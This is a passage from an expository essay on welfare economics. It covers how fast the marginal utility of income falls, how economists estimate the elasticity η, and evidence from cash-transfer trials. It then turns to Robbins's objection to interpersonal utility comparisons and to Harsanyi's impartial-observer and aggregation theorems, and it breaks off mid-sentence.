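Even where marginal utility rises, it often stops rising once we count a person's spending over months instead of a single day. Suppose spending $10 in a day gives Ana a utility of 2 and spending $20 gives her 6, so the second $10 adds more than the first. Two $10 days give her 4 in total, while a $20 day and a day with nothing give her 6. If Ana can move money between days, she will alternate between spending $20 and spending nothing. An income averaging $10 a day is then worth 3 a day to her, half as much as $20 a day, so her marginal utility is constant over the longer period even though it rises within a day. The popcorn lover can do the same by skipping a week and having butter the next.

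The economists Martin Bailey, Mancur Olson and Paul Wonnacott argued in 1980 that people who can borrow and lend do not have rising marginal utility of income. The argument is good when applied to people with a bank account, but Karelis was writing about people who have no savings and can borrow only at ruinous interest, and they may be unable to move money from one day to another.

Averaging over many people also smooths out thresholds. Imagine a thousand people saving for a $1,000 sofa, each at a different stage. If each receives a dollar, about one of them will be able to buy the sofa today, and if each receives two dollars, about two will. In both cases the average benefit of a dollar is a thousandth of the value of a sofa, although nearly all of the benefit goes to the few people who reach the price. For a policy that affects thousands of people, the first dollar each person receives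 is therefore worth as much, on average, as the last.

The exceptions to falling marginal utility that are most likely to remain are needs that people must meet in full by a deadline and can't save or borrow for. Enough food to stay alive is one such need, and a ransom or a rent payment that prevents eviction may be others. Averaging over people won't remove these thresholds if a large group is about equally far below one, as may happen after a flood or a crop failure.

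The philosopher David Schmidtz raised a different kind of objection, one that doesn't average out. He imagined Joe Rich, who has more corn than he can usefully eat. A hungry person would get more from eating Joe's second unit than Joe would, but Joe would have planted it, so redistribution takes "seed corn out of production" (quoted in The Mises Review's *The Myth of Redistributive Justice*, 2006). In *On the Utility of Equal Shares* (2012), Schmidtz concluded that the argument for equality from diminishing marginal utility fails, and he thought it could even favour inequality in a world where people produce things.

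Joe's marginal utility from eating corn still falls in this story, which is why he plants it. Schmidtz showed that taking a dollar from a rich person can make other people worse off too. The size of their loss depends on who would have benefited from investing the dollar. If a dollar does four times as much good for a poorer person as for Joe, leaving it with Joe is just as good only if investing it eventually brings a dollar's worth of benefit to people that poor, or four dollars' worth to people as rich as Joe. Some investments may well do so. Poor people can also invest, for instance in schooling, and governments can invest tax revenue.

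### A curve with one adjustable number

To describe how fast marginal utility falls, economists usually use the *isoelastic* function

u(y) = y^(1−η)/(1−η), or u(y) = ln y when η = 1,

where y is income. Marginal utility is then y^(−η). The number η (the Greek letter eta) is the *elasticity of marginal utility*. When income rises by one percent, marginal utility falls by about η percent, whatever the income was to begin with. At η = 0 each dollar adds the same amount, and at η = 1 we are back to Bernoulli's logarithm. Equitable Growth (2025), a report from an American think tank on weighting the effects of policies by income, calls this model "simple and very common".

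The higher values of η are strong assumptions. At η = 2, utility is −1/y, where y is income (it can be negative because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary). Halving someone's income lowers their utility by 1/y. No gain, however large, can raise it by that much, because −1/y always stays below zero. They would therefore turn down an even chance of losing half their income or winning any sum of money. Under logarithmic utility, an even chance of doubling their income would be enough to make up for the risk of halving it.

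Now suppose Ana has $20,000, Ben has $80,000, and they share a utility curve. The ratio of Ana's marginal utility to Ben's is (80,000/20,000)^η, or 4^η. This ratio determines how much of each dollar can be lost on the way from Ben to Ana before the transfer stops raising total utility. If η is 1, the ratio is 4, and a small transfer raises total utility as long as Ana receives more than 25 cents of each dollar Ben gives up.

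| η | One dollar for Ana counts as this many for Ben | Most that can be lost from each dollar moved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.3 | 56% |
| 1 | 4 | 75% |
| 1.26 | 5.7 | 83% |
| 1.61 | 9.3 | 89% |
| 2.05 | 17.1 | 94% |

Every value of η above 1 in the table comes from a published estimate or its margin of error, so the dispute over η matters a great deal in practice. The losses apply only to the first dollar moved, since the ratio shrinks as the two incomes get closer.

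### How economists estimate η

The American economist Irving Fisher was already trying to measure the marginal utility curve for money in 1927. His essay *A Statistical Method for Measuring ‘Marginal Utility’* used a unit he called the "wantab", and he remarked that nobody had previously thought the curve could be derived from statistics, even in theory. Economists have since tried many kinds of data, but with each method they have to assume something about people to infer the shape of their utility from what they do or report.

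**Choices under risk.** Bernoulli described a Petersburg merchant who has 10,000 rubles' worth of goods at sea. Five ships in a hundred are lost, and insurance costs 800 rubles. With logarithmic utility, the merchant should insure only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles. We can also work backwards from the insurance people buy to the utility curve that would explain it. In George Szpiro's 1986 model, people insure a share of their wealth equal to 1 − λ/η, where λ is the proportion by which premiums exceed claims. If premiums exceed claims by 30 percent and people insure 80 percent of their wealth, η is 0.3/0.2, or 1.5.

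The calculation assumes that people know the odds and that they dislike risk only because the marginal utility of money falls. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that falling marginal utility can't explain ordinary caution about small bets. If it were the only reason for caution, somebody who always turns down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich they are, would also have to turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum at all. Hardly anyone is that cautious, so people must have other reasons for refusing small bets. Low spending on insurance is also hard to interpret. Karelis noted that poorer families bought less life insurance, which would fit his theory, but admitted that they might just be unwilling to pay premiums above the fair price.

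A person whose marginal utility falls quickly wants to consume about the same amount every year, so a higher interest rate does little to make them postpone spending. Economists therefore measure how consumption growth responds to the real interest rate. In the usual equation, each extra percentage point of interest raises growth by 1/η points, where η measures how quickly marginal utility falls, so if growth rises by half a point, η is 2. The method assumes that people plan rationally and can borrow freely. When it uses national totals, it also misses changes in who makes up the population.

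**Demand for goods.** If people buy much more food when their incomes rise but only slightly less when its price rises, the marginal utility of money must be falling quickly. The economist Ragnar Frisch turned this into a formula in 1959. Suppose a one percent rise in income raises food purchases by 0.5 percent, a one percent rise in price lowers them by 0.35 percent (after compensating people for the lost purchasing power), and food takes a fifth of the budget. Then η = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5)/0.35, or about 1.3. The formula assumes that the utility people get from food doesn't depend on what else they have. This is implausible for goods people eat together, such as butter and popcorn, which is partly why researchers tend to treat all food as one good.

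**Tax schedules.** Suppose legislators set income tax so that everybody loses the same amount of utility. With a logarithmic curve, taking the same percentage from everyone would achieve this, so a progressive tax implies that η is above 1. More exactly, η equals ln(1 − marginal tax rate) divided by ln(1 − average tax rate). A taxpayer who pays 20 percent overall and 30 percent on the last dollar gives an η of 1.6. Fisher had a similar idea. In his essay in *Economic essays*, he described taxation as the one field where people had already put figures on what money is worth at different incomes. But legislators also worry about incentives and interest groups. Even if they did aim at equal sacrifice, the estimate of η would reflect their opinion of the curve, and using it to justify the same tax rates would be circular.

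**Reported happiness.** Surveys ask people how happy or satisfied they are, often on a scale from 0 to 10, and researchers look for the value of η that best fits the answers at different incomes. This avoids inferring utility from choices, but it assumes that the answers measure utility and that each step on the scale represents the same change in utility. A 7 may also mean different things to different people.

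Researchers have also surveyed experts and run laboratory experiments in which people divide money between an earlier and a later date. The experts presumably base their opinions on results from the other methods. The experiments use real money, so the sums are usually small and the delays short.

### The estimates

The best-known estimate from happiness surveys is in *The marginal utility of income* (Layard, Mayraz and Nickell, 2008), which used six surveys covering more than 50 countries between 1972 and 2005. Its estimates of η ranged from 1.19 to 1.34, with a combined estimate of 1.26, meaning that marginal utility fell by about 1.26% when income rose by 1%.

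Layard, Mayraz and Nickell (2006), an earlier draft with the same title, describes the method in detail. The researchers studied people aged 30 to 55, whose current income is a fairly good guide to what they usually earn, and adjusted for sex, age, education, marriage and employment. They then ran the same regression with different values of η to see which fitted best. Two of the surveys followed the same people over several years, so the researchers could also compare each person's happiness at different incomes. This helps because cheerful people may get better-paid jobs, which would make money seem to raise happiness more than it does.

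They also checked whether people squeeze their answers together near the top of the scale. If so, reported happiness levels off faster than true happiness, and the estimate of η comes out too high. In the draft, they found signs of squeezing, but correcting for it lowered the estimate only from about 1.3 to about 1.2. The correction is small because income moves people only a short way along the scale. In the German data, raising a person's answer by one point took roughly a quadrupling of income.

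The agreement between the surveys is impressive, though less so than agreement between six independent measurements would be, because the questions were similar and the equation was the same. The curve is also least certain at very low incomes, where Karelis would want to test it. The researchers left out people with extreme incomes, whose answers didn't fit the pattern. They reasonably suspected that people reporting very low incomes were having an unusually bad year or had given wrong figures, but without those people, we can learn little from the 1.26 about how much a dollar helps the very poorest.

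A much larger study, a 2023 meta-analysis, pooled 1,711 estimates of η from 158 American and British studies. Their average was 1.61, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.18 to 2.05. This average gave more weight to precise estimates and adjusted for studies that supplied many estimates from the same data. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of the estimates barely changed it.

The interval describes uncertainty about the average, and the individual estimates are much more scattered. Most came from the saving method. Of those, 14 percent were negative, which would mean that marginal utility rises with income, 26 percent were above 5, and more than half could not be statistically distinguished from zero. An average of such scattered estimates can still be precise, but it is trustworthy only if their errors cancel out. If the saving method has a consistent bias, adding more studies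 that use it won't correct the average.

The average estimate also varied between groups of studies. It was about 1.7 in studies of saving and 1.2 in studies of demand, 1.7 in American studies and 1.3 in British ones, and 1.9 in older studies and 1.1 in those from this century. None of these differences was statistically significant once the analysis considered them all together. Still, anyone who trusted only the newer studies would choose a figure close to 1, the value implied by Bernoulli's logarithm.

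The estimate of η even depends on how results are averaged. Saving studies usually estimate 1/η and then invert it. Suppose two studies estimate 1/η as 0.25 and 1. Averaging these gives 0.625, which implies an η of 1.6. Inverting them first gives 4 and 1, which average to 2.5.

One line of evidence suggests a much lower η. In 2017, James Hammitt, an economist who studies how people value risks to their lives, derived an upper limit for η from what people will pay to reduce their risk of dying. The limit is the percentage by which this amount rises when income rises by one percent, which a separate review estimated at about 0.6. If η were 0.6, a dollar for Ana would count as only 2.3 dollars for Ben. The meta-analysis set the result aside on the grounds that Hammitt's model treats attitudes to death too simply. It probably does, but models that assume people save with perfect foresight aren't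 obviously more realistic.

Hammitt (2026), in *Judging social priority and the marginal utility of income among individuals*, doubts that better statistics will settle the matter. He argues that every approach to estimating how marginal utility depends on income needs strong assumptions, and that the people using these approaches don't always recognise this. He concludes that analysts must use judgement to decide how much a dollar should count for different people. He seems right about the exact value, but the estimates are fairly consistent in showing that marginal utility falls over the middle range of incomes, and a value around 1 to 1.6 would fit most of the averages.

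### Giving people money

Lotteries give people money by chance, so studying players is a better way to measure money's effect on satisfaction than comparing people who already have different incomes. Erik Lindqvist and colleagues followed Swedish lottery players for up to 22 years and found that winning had a lasting positive effect on life satisfaction. When the winnings are converted into yearly income, satisfaction rises by about 0.38 points out of 10 each time income is multiplied by 2.7 (one unit of log income). Comparisons between richer and poorer Americans give 0.31. The similarity suggests that money makes people more satisfied, and that the pattern among Americans isn't just due to happy people earning more.

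In *Wealth redistribution promotes happiness* (2022), Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn tested how much happiness a cash gift brings to people with different incomes. They gave $10,000 each to 200 people in seven countries, using $2 million from two wealthy donors, and compared them with another 100 people. Recipients in the lower-income countries (Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya) gained about three times as much happiness as those in the higher-income countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States). The researchers could still detect a benefit at household incomes of up to $123,000.

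That is the pattern we would expect if marginal utility falls, but it doesn't give a reliable value for η. A $10,000 gift doubles the year's income of somebody on $10,000, and its later dollars add less utility than its first. With logarithmic utility (η = 1), that person would gain 3.8 times as much as somebody on $50,000. At η = 1.61, they would gain 8.7 times as much. These figures are crude because they treat a one-off gift as a year's extra income, when people can spread it over several years. The participants were also volunteers recruited through social media, and people in Kenya and Canada differ in more than income.

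Other trials have had less encouraging results. Ania Jaroszewicz and colleagues gave low-income Americans $500, $2,000 or nothing during the pandemic, and reported in 2022 that the money did not improve how recipients said they were doing. They suggested that the money may have made people more aware of the needs they still couldn't meet. This result could support Karelis's view, since each payment may have relieved only one of many troubles. But then $2,000 should have helped noticeably more than $500, unless it was also too little.

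In a trial that the non-profit OpenResearch reported in 2024, a thousand low-income adults in Texas and Illinois received $1,000 a month for three years, and two thousand others received $50 a month. The larger payments reduced stress and mental distress in the first year, but the difference had disappeared by the second. People may have got used to the money, or their circumstances may have changed in ways the surveys missed.

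Both American trials were limited to people with low incomes, so neither compared what the same sum does for rich and poor. Even if the effect on poor people is small, marginal utility could still fall steeply if the effect on rich people is smaller still. The ratio between the two effects matters more than the size of either when deciding who should get a dollar. But if the gains are small or temporary even for poor people, random variation can easily hide the difference between their gains and everyone else's.

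### Why a measured curve need not be a shared one

Suppose all the methods agreed on η. They still wouldn't have shown that Ana and Ben get the same utility from the same income. Let each person's utility be

uᵢ(y) = aᵢ + kᵢ u(y),

where u is the isoelastic function, aᵢ is a fixed amount that depends on the person, and kᵢ is a multiplier. Marginal utility is then kᵢ y^(−η). A one percent rise in income lowers it by about η percent whether kᵢ is 1 or 10. As with Ben's cookie scale, multiplying by ten changes none of his choices, so studies of insurance or saving can find the same η for both of them without revealing that Ben gains ten times as much from each dollar.

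Comparing people with different incomes can also make marginal utility appear to fall when it is constant for each person. Suppose three people earn $20,000, $40,000 and $80,000 and have utilities of 4, 5 and 6. These points fit a logarithmic curve, with each doubling of income adding one unit. But each person's utility could instead rise in a straight line, by 0.2, 0.125 and 0.075 units respectively for every thousand dollars. The curve would then reflect only differences between the three people.

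Following the same people over time helps to rule that out, because it shows what happens when one person's income changes. But the equation that Layard and colleagues used allowed each person a different aᵢ while assuming the same multiplier for everyone. They conceded in their draft that the effect of income might vary somewhat between people, but argued that it couldn't vary much because their estimates were so precise. That argument is weak, because with enough respondents researchers can estimate an average precisely even if individuals differ widely. For example, if the multipliers averaged 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, a sample of ten thousand well-measured people would still give the average to within about 0.02.

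The larger η is, the less the case for helping poorer people depends on assuming that everyone has the same curve. If Ana earns $20,000 and Ben earns $80,000, Ben gains more from an extra dollar only if his multiplier is more than 4^η times hers, which is 4 times if η is 1 and about 9.3 times if η is 1.61. But η hardly matters when two people have nearly equal incomes. If Ben earned $22,000 instead, he would gain more than Ana with a multiplier only 17 percent larger than hers, even if η were 1.61.

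## Why people's choices do not settle who gains more

If everything gave Ben ten times as much utility as it gives Ana, he would still buy, save and insure exactly as he does now, so his choices can't show whether he gains more than she does. The British economist Lionel Robbins based the best-known objection to the argument for equal shares on this problem. In *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932), he complained that most English economists assumed as an axiom that moving income from rich to poor raises total utility, provided production doesn't suffer. He accepted that one person values each further unit of a good less than the last, but denied that this shows anything about how a rich man's last pound compares with a poor man's.

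Suppose two economists disagree about whether A prefers one good to another at certain prices. They can ask him, or offer him both at those prices and see which he chooses. But if they disagree about whether A gets more satisfaction from £1,000 than B gets from £2,000, neither method settles it. Each man may insist that he gets more, and neither can look into the other's mind to check. Robbins wrote that testing their blood "would be a test of blood, not satisfaction".

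Robbins imagined someone from another civilisation claiming that members of his caste got ten times as much satisfaction from a given income as members of a lower one. In a comment published in 1938, Robbins said that a story he had read somewhere had brought his doubts to a head. In the story, an official in India explained Bentham's utilitarianism to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that it couldn't be right, because he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable standing nearby. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin, but he couldn't see how to prove him wrong.

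The economist William Stanley Jevons made much the same point in 1871. In a passage quoted in *The Inscrutability of the Mind* (Levy and Peart, 2016), he wrote that one mind might be a thousand times as susceptible as another, but we could never discover it if the difference was "in a like ratio in all directions". If Ben felt only music ten times as strongly, he would spend more on concerts and less on everything else, and his choices would reveal the difference. Even Bentham had doubts about adding different people's happiness, which he compared to adding 20 apples to 20 pears, as quoted in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Binmore, 2009).

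### Whether an untestable claim is a value judgement

Robbins claimed that no observation can test a comparison between two people's satisfactions, and that anyone who makes such a comparison is therefore making a value judgement. The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Nobody can now find out how many sparrows were in London at noon on a particular day in 1700, but a guess at the number isn't a value judgement. Robbins also argued that assumptions about people's capacities are conventions because they differ between societies. But societies have also disagreed about what causes disease, which is a question of fact, so disagreement alone doesn't show that an assumption is a convention.

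He seems to have confused how large a satisfaction is with how much it matters. Ranking A's preference above B's "in order of importance", as he put it, is a value judgement. But someone can believe that A's toothache hurts more than B's and still think that B should see the dentist first, so comparing their pain is not a value judgement. The Brahmin's claim was about how much happiness he could feel, so it was not a value judgement either, even though it served his caste.

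Robbins also had a separate, better argument about values. Even if economists could prove that a tax raises total utility, he wrote, it wouldn't follow that a government ought to levy it. Scarantino, in *On the Role of Values in Economic Science*, separates this argument from the one about comparisons, and it would hold even if we could measure utility directly. Mongin (2018) argues that neither the neutrality of science nor the rule against deriving "ought" from "is" justifies separating economics from ethics as strongly as Robbins did.

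By 1938 Robbins stated the claim about values more cautiously. Hammond (2012), in *Interpersonal comparisons of utility*, quotes him as saying that his own comparisons were "more like judgments of value" than judgements of verifiable fact. He was surprised that people thought he wanted economists to stop giving advice. According to Mises Wire's *The Problem of Measuring the Utility Gained from Taxes*, he wanted them to state their assumption openly, by saying that *if* people have equal capacities for satisfaction, then a transfer has raised social welfare. He thought economists should keep making that assumption, for ethical reasons. Robbins (1997), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a reprint of the 1938 comment, calls the practical implications of his dispute with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender".

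Other economists went further and denied that such comparisons mean anything. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto wrote that a sum of different people's utilities "is an expression which has no meaning" (quoted in Drakopoulos, 1989, *The Historical Perspective of the Problem of Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*). Kenneth Arrow took the same view in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), which contains his impossibility theorem. If they were right, neither the Brahmin's claim nor its denial could be true or false.

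Drakopoulos (2022), in *Value Judgements, Positivism and Utility Comparisons in Economics*, traces much of this attitude to logical positivism, a philosophical movement of the 1920s and 1930s. Its members held that a statement about the world has meaning only if observation could verify it. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude much that Robbins allowed, such as a man's report of his own satisfaction, which nobody else can check. Arrow's denial is more plausible if a utility number only summarizes a person's choices. Comparing Ana's utility with Ben's would then require some link between their choices, which the choices themselves don't provide.

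### What a complete record of choices leaves open

Suppose we knew every choice Ana and Ben would ever make between guaranteed outcomes. We could then rank the outcomes for each of them. Matching the two rankings by position, so that Ana's second-best option counts as equal to Ben's second-best, would make the comparison depend on how we list the options. If Ana ranks cake above a cookie and a cookie above nothing, the cookie comes second, but if we count four kinds of cake separately, it comes fifth. *The impossibility of interpersonal utility comparisons*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that once gambles count as options, there are infinitely many options above and below any that is neither best nor worst, so counting positions can't work.

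Choices between gambles also fix the relative sizes of the steps on each person's scale but, as in the cookie example, leave its zero and unit open. If u_A is a function that fits all of Ana's choices and u_B one that fits all of Ben's, then so do

a + b·u_A for Ana, and c + d·u_B for Ben,

where b and d are any positive numbers. The constants a and c drop out when we look at gains. The ratio of Ben's gain to Ana's is d/b times the ratio we started with, so we need to know d/b. Every entry in the records is a choice by one of them, so no entry tells us anything about d/b, and lengthening the records won't help.

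Even a choice that involves both people, such as a sale, doesn't show which of them gains more. Robbins considered somebody who buys a loaf of bread for sixpence. The buyer would rather have the loaf than anything else sixpence would buy, and the baker would rather have the sixpence than the loaf. Both gain, and economists can explain the sale without comparing their gains.

If Ana gives Ben a gift, we can't tell from her choice whether she cares a lot about a small gain to him or a little about a large one. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth described a person who maximises their own utility plus somebody else's multiplied by a "coefficient of effective sympathy", as Levy and Peart recount. Suppose Ana loses 1 unit of utility by making the gift, Ben gains 4, and her coefficient is ½. She counts his gain as 2, which is more than she loses, so she makes the gift. Now multiply Ben's utility scale by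 ten and divide her coefficient by ten. His gain becomes 40 and her coefficient becomes 1/20, so she still counts his gain as 2 and makes the same choice.

A father who cares equally about his two children avoids this problem, because he counts both of their gains in full. If he gives his one cinema ticket to his daughter, we learn only that he thinks she will enjoy it more. He must have based that opinion on something other than his own choices.

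### Two bids for a bicycle

Markets seem to compare people all the time, because whoever offers the most gets the good. *Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up to get something. If a good adds a small amount of utility g to somebody with income m, they will pay up to the price p at which the money they give up is worth as much to them as the good. Each dollar is worth about u′(m), the marginal utility of money, so p × u′(m) ≈ g, and therefore

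willingness to pay ≈ g / u′(m).

Suppose a shop has one second-hand bicycle. Ana, who has $20,000 a year, would ride it to work. Ben, who has $80,000, would ride it on sunny weekends. Assume for the moment that they share the logarithmic curve for money, so that a dollar adds 1/20,000 to Ana's utility and 1/80,000 to Ben's. Suppose also that the bicycle would add 0.005 to her utility and 0.002 to his. Ana will then pay up to 0.005 × 20,000, or $100, and Ben will pay up to 0.002 × 80,000, or $160. Ben outbids Ana and gets the bicycle, although it would do her two and a half times as much good.

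(The formula works only for small gains. If something added 2 to Ana's utility, the formula would have her paying $40,000, which is twice her income. The exact answer is about $17,300.)

In real life we would see the bids and the incomes, but not the gains. To conclude that Ana would gain more, we have to assume that the bids reflect what the bicycle would do for each bidder, that the marginal utility of money falls fast enough, and that Ana and Ben have the same curve for money. Without the last assumption, Ben may get more out of everything, including the other things he could buy with $160.

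| Ben's multiplier | What the bicycle adds for Ben | What a dollar adds for Ben | Ben's highest bid | Who gains more from the bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0000125 | $160 | Ana |
| 2.5 | 0.005 | 0.00003125 | $160 | Neither |
| 4 | 0.008 | 0.00005 | $160 | Ben |

The multiplier scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so it cancels out and Ben bids $160 in every row. Hammitt relies on this point when he argues against giving fixed weights to rich and poor people's dollars. If Ana and Ben do share a curve, though, marginal utility doesn't have to fall very fast for her to gain more. She does so as long as η is above about 0.34, well below the averages that most studies find.

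A high bid may come from a large gain, from having plenty of money, or from both. Economists who treat the highest bid as a sign of the largest gain assume that a dollar is worth the same to every bidder. Those who correct the bids for income assume instead that utility depends on income in the same way for everyone.

### Doing without comparisons

Economists who took Robbins seriously tried to avoid comparing utility between people. In 1939 Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks, two former members of his circle at the London School of Economics, helped found the "new welfare economics". Its basic rule, taken from Pareto, was that a change is an improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

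Almost no policy meets that standard. Harrod's example in 1938 was the repeal of the Corn Laws, the duties that had kept grain expensive in Britain. Repeal made bread cheaper for millions of people but reduced the value of landowners' land. Under Pareto's rule, we can't call repeal an improvement, even if only one landowner had lost a single pound, and we can't call it a mistake either. Drakopoulos notes that Arrow's impossibility theorem then undermined attempts to go beyond the rule without comparing utility between people.

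Kaldor suggested asking whether the winners *could* compensate the losers and still be better off. Suppose the shop was going to give the bicycle to Ana but gives it to Ben instead. The bicycle is worth $100 to her and $160 to him, so Ben could pay her $130 and both would prefer that to the original plan. If he does pay her, we don't need to compare their gains. But the change meets Kaldor's condition even if Ben pays nothing, and on the original figures Ana then loses 0.005 while Ben gains 0.002. Anyone who calls that an improvement has given up Pareto's rule and is comparing two people in money, by deciding that Ben's $160 outweighs Ana's $100.

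All this shows how much we lose by refusing to compare utility between people. Binmore thinks a rational ethics would have very little content without these comparisons. But needing them doesn't show that they are true, since we might need comparisons we can't make.

### Evidence about other minds

People compare each other's feelings every day and don't seem to do it at random. The economist David Friedman points out that parents compare their children's feelings when one wants an outing and the other doesn't, and that we read the strength of people's preferences in their faces and voices. He has no serious doubt that a stranger would suffer more from being tortured to death than he himself would from stubbing his toe. Ian Little, who had strongly criticised arguing from ignorance, held that such comparisons are ordinarily judgements of fact, based on how people look, talk and behave.

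When we infer from a groan that someone is in pain, or how bad the pain is, we rely on them being built much as we are. Robbins could reply that a groan is evidence only of groaning, just as a blood test is evidence only about blood. But if we can't infer from a groan how bad a pain is, it's hard to see how we can infer that there is any pain at all, and Robbins never doubted that other people have feelings.

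The philosopher Donald Davidson tried to show that we can't avoid this. According to Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, Davidson argued that we make sense of other people's behaviour by projecting parts of our own minds onto them. When Ben runs for shelter, I assume he believes it's raining and wants to stay dry, because that is roughly what I would believe and want. Davidson concluded that anyone who interprets another person already has a basis for comparing themselves with that person.

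Ruth Weintraub objected in 1998 that this isn't enough to compare strengths of desire. To interpret people, she argued, we have to place everyone's utilities on a scale with the same top and bottom, but we impose that scale ourselves. Setting both Ana's and Ben's greatest joy at 1 doesn't show that the two joys are equal. Rossi (2011) tried to repair the argument with a *principle of similarity*, which says that we interpret people on the assumption that they would form the same preferences in the same circumstances. If we are justified in believing this, we can compare how strong their preferences are. Gandjour replies that the principle starts from people in the same circumstances, whereas we usually want to compare people in different ones, such as Ana on $20,000 and Ben on $80,000. Harsanyi tried to make such comparisons using preferences between whole lives.

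Harsanyi defended his own version of the principle on more modest grounds, as the simplest and least arbitrary hypothesis. This seems the best answer to the Brahmin. The Brahmin believed that two men with similar bodies, who laughed and wept at similar things, differed tenfold in how much they felt, and that the difference happened to follow caste. Suppose a nurse had swapped two babies at birth, one from each caste. Would their capacity for happiness have depended on their birth parents or their upbringing? Either answer would commit the Brahmin to a cause that ought to have other observable effects. If he said it had none, nobody could refute him. But people can protect almost any factual claim in this way, and we don't usually conclude that those claims are value judgements.

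This reply is weaker when people differ in ways that we can see. Simplicity counts against differences that nothing would explain, so the principle of similarity gives us much less reason to treat visibly different people as equal. The principle also gives no exact figures. It makes a hidden factor of ten unlikely between two people who seem alike, but it gives little reason for or against a factor of 1.2.

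### A million dollars for a billionaire

The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to Robbins that $1,000 surely does more for someone about to go hungry than for Bill Gates. Putnam granted that science can't measure the difference, but thought people could reach a democratic consensus about it. Mises Wire, which is published by a libertarian institute, replies that Robbins also thought people should agree to make such assumptions, and only denied that they were scientific. The reply is fair on that point. A consensus may be only a shared convention, and the Brahmin would not become right because everyone in his society agreed with him.

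Judging who gains more may involve more than a convention. Suppose a million dollars could go either to an ordinary earner with $100,000 in savings or to somebody with a billion dollars. If both have logarithmic utility in wealth, the earner gains ln 11, or about 2.4, and the billionaire gains ln 1.001, or about 0.001. The billionaire would gain more only if his utility were multiplied by more than about 2,400 relative to the earner's. Even if marginal utility fell much more slowly, with η at 0.6, he would need a multiplier of about 100, which is ten times what the Brahmin claimed.

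We treat a judgment about who would gain more as a belief about facts, because we would revise it if we learned certain things. If we learned that the earner was in an irreversible coma, or that kidnappers were holding the billionaire's daughter and his fortune was frozen, we would reconsider who would gain more. If we learned that the earner was a thief, we might reconsider who *should* get the money, but not who would gain more from it. If we had merely agreed to count everyone equally, news of a coma or a kidnapping would not require us to revise that agreement.

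A follower of Robbins can correctly answer that all these revisions assume the two people have roughly similar capacities, and that nothing we learn about comas tests that assumption. The earner might work hard for a year to get the million, while the billionaire might not give up an afternoon for it, but that raises the same difficulty as Marshall's example of the clerks in the rain.

How serious this is depends on what utility stands for. If it only summarizes choices, there is no fact about who gains more until somebody adds a common unit, and Putnam's consensus would amount to choosing one. If it stands for how people feel, or for how well their lives go in some other sense, there can be a fact about who gains more even though no choice reveals it. We then have good grounds to think the earner gains more, because what we know about people counts against a difference in capacity of 2,400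 times, or even 100. We have much weaker grounds to think Ana gains more from the bicycle, because Ben would gain more if his multiplier were only a little above 2.5.

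## Building a common scale from preferences

If utility numbers only summarise choices, they don't show how Ana's scale relates to Ben's, so somebody has to supply that link. Economists and philosophers have tried to do this using only preferences, without measuring what anyone feels. An easy case is a good test of any such scale. Ana has diabetes and needs insulin, Ben would like a cookie, and only one of them can have what they want. Almost everyone would agree that Ana gains more, so an adequate scale should rank her gain above Ben's.

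### Preferences about being someone else

Makena prefers meat to fish, and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have a preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. Philosophers call this an *extended preference*. Greaves and Lederman (2016), who give this example in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, point out that a full ranking of this sort already contains level comparisons. If the ranking also covers gambles, von Neumann and Morgenstern's method turns it into one cardinal scale for both people, which lets us compare their gains.

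Makena can have preferences about being Laurence even though becoming him is impossible, just as a sick person can prefer to be well while knowing that no cure exists. Greaves and Lederman conclude that extended preferences are simply preferences, although nobody can act on them.

Harsanyi approached extended preferences through the causes of people's tastes. He wrote a person's utility as

Uᵢ = V(Aᵢ, Rᵢ),

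where Aᵢ is the person's position, meaning the resources and circumstances they have, and Rᵢ lists whatever explains their tastes, such as genes, education and experience. V stands for the psychological laws that lead from these causes to utility, so it is the same function for everyone. His *similarity postulate* puts the idea in words: people who are alike in every relevant cause get the same utility from the same position.

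This postulate is much weaker than the same-curve assumption. It allows Ana and Ben to get different utility from $20,000 if something about them explains the difference.

It is also too weak to show who gains more when people differ. Suppose R records only whether someone has diabetes, and V fits every choice that diabetics and healthy people make. If we multiply V by ten for diabetics only, any two diabetics in the same position still get the same utility, as do any two healthy people, and nobody's choices change. But the utility a diabetic gains from an extra dollar, relative to what a healthy person gains, is now ten times what it was. To rule this out, Harsanyi needs someone who can compare the two lives, so he introduces an imaginary observer.

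### What Harsanyi's theorems prove

Harsanyi's impartial observer has to judge social policies without knowing who they will turn out to be. They have an equal chance of being each member of society, with that person's position and tastes. Mongin and Pivato, in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, set out what the theorem assumes, besides individuals who themselves choose between gambles as von Neumann and Morgenstern require:

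- The observer's own preferences between gambles meet the same requirements.
- One policy is better for society than another if the observer would rather take an equal chance of being each person under it.
- When the observer imagines being a particular person, they rank that person's options as the person does. Harsanyi called this the *principle of acceptance*.

So the observer ranks policies by the average of everyone's utility. Suppose that, on the observer's scale, being Ana is worth 1 without a cookie and 4 with it, and being Ben is worth 9 without it and 11 with it. If Ana gets the cookie, the observer has an even chance of 4 or 9, which averages 6.5. If Ben gets it, the observer has an even chance of 1 or 11, which averages 6. The observer therefore prefers to give the cookie to Ana.

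The theorem justifies taking the average, but the four numbers come from the observer's own preferences between being Ana and being Ben. Another observer who also meets every assumption might put Ben's two situations at 90 and 110, and so give the cookie to Ben.

Even observers who rank all four situations in the same order may disagree, because some are more cautious than others. A very cautious observer would care most about avoiding the life worth 1. Mongin and Pivato credit this point to the economist Prasanta Pattanaik. They also report a problem with the equal chances. If observers may choose their own odds of being each person, there are as many impartial rankings as sets of odds.

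Harsanyi's other result, the aggregation theorem, needs no imaginary swapping of lives. It assumes that each individual, and also whoever judges for society, chooses between gambles as von Neumann and Morgenstern require. It also assumes that society follows any preference that everyone shares. Social welfare must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

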